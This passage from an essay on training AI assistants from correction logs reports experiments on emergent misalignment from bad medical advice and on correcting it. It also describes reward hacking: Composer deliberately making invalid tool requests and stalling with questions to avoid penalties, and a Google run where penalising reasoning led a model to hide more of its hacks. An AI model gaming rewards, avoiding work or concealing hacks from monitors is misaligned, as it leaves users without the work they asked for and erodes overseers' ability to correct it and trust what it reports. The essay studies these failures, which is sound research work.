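| Half deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 25% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers beat deleting them by 7.3 percentage points, and correcting half beat deleting them by 12.3 points. For a tenth, the difference could be due to chance. Correction also beat deletion with a different base model and with bad financial advice.

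The corrected answers themselves seem to have reduced misalignment, in addition to lowering the share of bad data. Correcting an answer lowers that share more than deleting it does, because the dataset stays the same size, but this can't fully explain the results. When Epifano deleted half of the bad answers, the rest made up 33% of the data, and the trained model gave misaligned answers 26.3% of the time. When he instead corrected a quarter of them, bad answers still made up 38% of the data, but the model gave misaligned answers 19.5% of the time.

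The correct answers did not all have to address the original questions. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new medical questions, the misalignment rate was 23.1%, roughly midway between the rates for deletion and correction. He also tried to repair models that had already learned the bad advice. A short round of training on corrections lowered their misalignment rate from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, while training on ordinary chat data lowered it only to 14.9%.

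These results support training on good corrections, but they do not show that a historical log would have the same effect. A language model wrote the corrections for the experiment, with instructions to be accurate and safe, to keep roughly the same length and to give real advice instead of a referral. The average score fell from 81.0 to 1.7 on a scale where 100 is the worst advice, and few historical logs contain corrections as complete as these.

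Two of Epifano's other tests more closely resemble an ordinary log. In one, the language model reworded a tenth of the bad answers but kept the bad advice, much as a person might polish a draft without noticing its error. The misalignment rate was 29.6%, no better than leaving the answers alone. In the other, he deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added accepted human answers from Stack Exchange about subjects such as bicycles and pets. The rate was 26.3%, not measurably different from deletion alone. When a language model rewrote those human answers, the rate fell to 21.8%. The human answers were not corrections, so this is only indirect evidence about logs, but it gives reason not to assume that any sound human text will reduce misalignment.

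The method also has limits. Epifano trained only a very small set of added parameters in one layer of the model, and the 56 questions cannot reveal every kind of misbehaviour. He cites research in which harmless training data removed the misalignment on such questions but not on prompts resembling the original bad examples, but he did not test for this.

### Only what people noticed

Even if every correction in a log is right, the log doesn't fully show how an assistant should behave, because people correct only what they notice. A model in training can exploit what they miss. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as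 failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognise as a fault because asking is sometimes right. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

GitHub reported that its November 2025 model showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the one it replaced, and that developers accepted them at a 26.5% higher rate. If both are relative changes, developers accepted about 4% fewer suggestions in total (0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.96). Many had asked for fewer interruptions, so this may well be an improvement. But the log cannot show how many of the missing suggestions would have been useful, because developers never had the chance to accept or reject them.

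Penalising visible faults can also make a model less likely to disclose them. In a small Google training run, separate from its products, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Words associated with reward hacking (gaming the grader instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

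Suppose the number of hacks rose in line with those signs. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would see a fall from 89 to 80 and conclude that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

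Google's run used a training penalty rather than a log of human corrections, but training on a log creates the same incentive if it penalises only the faults that users see. Jackson and colleagues reasonably reply that a simulated test gives a cheating model a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and object when it isn't, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. Users can report only the failures they notice, which excludes a hidden security flaw in code that appears to run well, and Cursor discovered the fall in editing by monitoring the model. A developer therefore also needs experts to examine a random sample of the outputs that nobody corrected.

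### One group's standard at one time

A log also reflects the preferences of the people who made the corrections. Jin and colleagues had a language model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About half (49.9%) preferred long, informative responses, 36.0% preferred concise ones, and the rest had no clear preference. A model that learned the more common preference would be wrong for 42% of the users with a clear preference. Users agreed more on other questions. For example, 84.5% wanted a serious, professional tone and only 4.9% wanted a casual one.

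Programmers disagree too. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026) report in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* that some developers wanted fewer suggestions while others wanted Copilot to do more, and that no single default could satisfy everyone. GitHub now lets each developer choose how readily Copilot offers suggestions.

The best answer to this objection is to keep different people's corrections separate. Jin and colleagues summarise each user's past conversations in a short description and include it in preference training, so that a long response can be better for one user and worse for another. Frequent retraining similarly deals with changes over time. Cursor can replace its Composer model several times a day, and the model's rewards come almost entirely from reactions to the current version.

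Personal standards are much less suitable when the result affects someone else. Suppose a manufacturer's employee keeps deleting safety warnings from an assistant's drafts of product manuals. A model that adapts to this employee will stop writing the warnings, even though the customers who need them could never correct the drafts. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that what counts as harmful varies with people, cultures, time and place, and concluded that whoever deploys an AI system must take responsibility for how it defines alignment. A log can inform that definition, but someone still has to decide whose corrections count.

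### The change without the reason

Suppose an assistant answers a question about headaches and the user deletes the sentence "See a doctor today". The user may have thought the advice too cautious for a mild headache, may already have seen a doctor, or may dislike being told what to do. Each reason has different implications for how the assistant should answer next time, but the log contains the same deletion in all three cases.

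A user may correct an assistant that hasn't made a mistake. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, quotes one developer who usually has to correct the agent because "I didn't communicate something". The agent's first attempt may have been a sensible reading of incomplete instructions. A preference pair that omits the new information would penalise the agent for failing to guess it, just as clinicians' edits can penalise a model for omitting a test result it never received.

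Some newer logs contain more explanation. *AgentPack* (2025) collects 1.8 million code edits that people made together with coding agents, and notes that the agents' descriptions are often much more detailed than human commit messages. These descriptions are useful for teaching a model to carry out an instruction, but they are weaker evidence of what a person wanted. The agent wrote them, and a language model can give a plausible reason that nobody had, as Llama did when it rewrote code review comments.

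A more cautious approach is to work out the reason for a correction while the conversation is still available. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections of a coding agent into written rules, without retraining the model. The system processes each correction alongside the recent conversation, bases the rule on the user's own words, and determines whether it applies to one project or more widely. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the rule does not take effect.

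A rule can still be a bad guess, so Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, tests rules before using them. His tool looks for corrections a developer keeps making, writes one instruction to prevent them, and replays saved tasks to check whether the instruction helps. The test needs repeated trials because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Neither system recovers the reasons behind an old log when the people who wrote it have left. But a developer can read a written rule and delete it if it misstates what they meant, which is much harder once training has spread the correction across a model's parameters.
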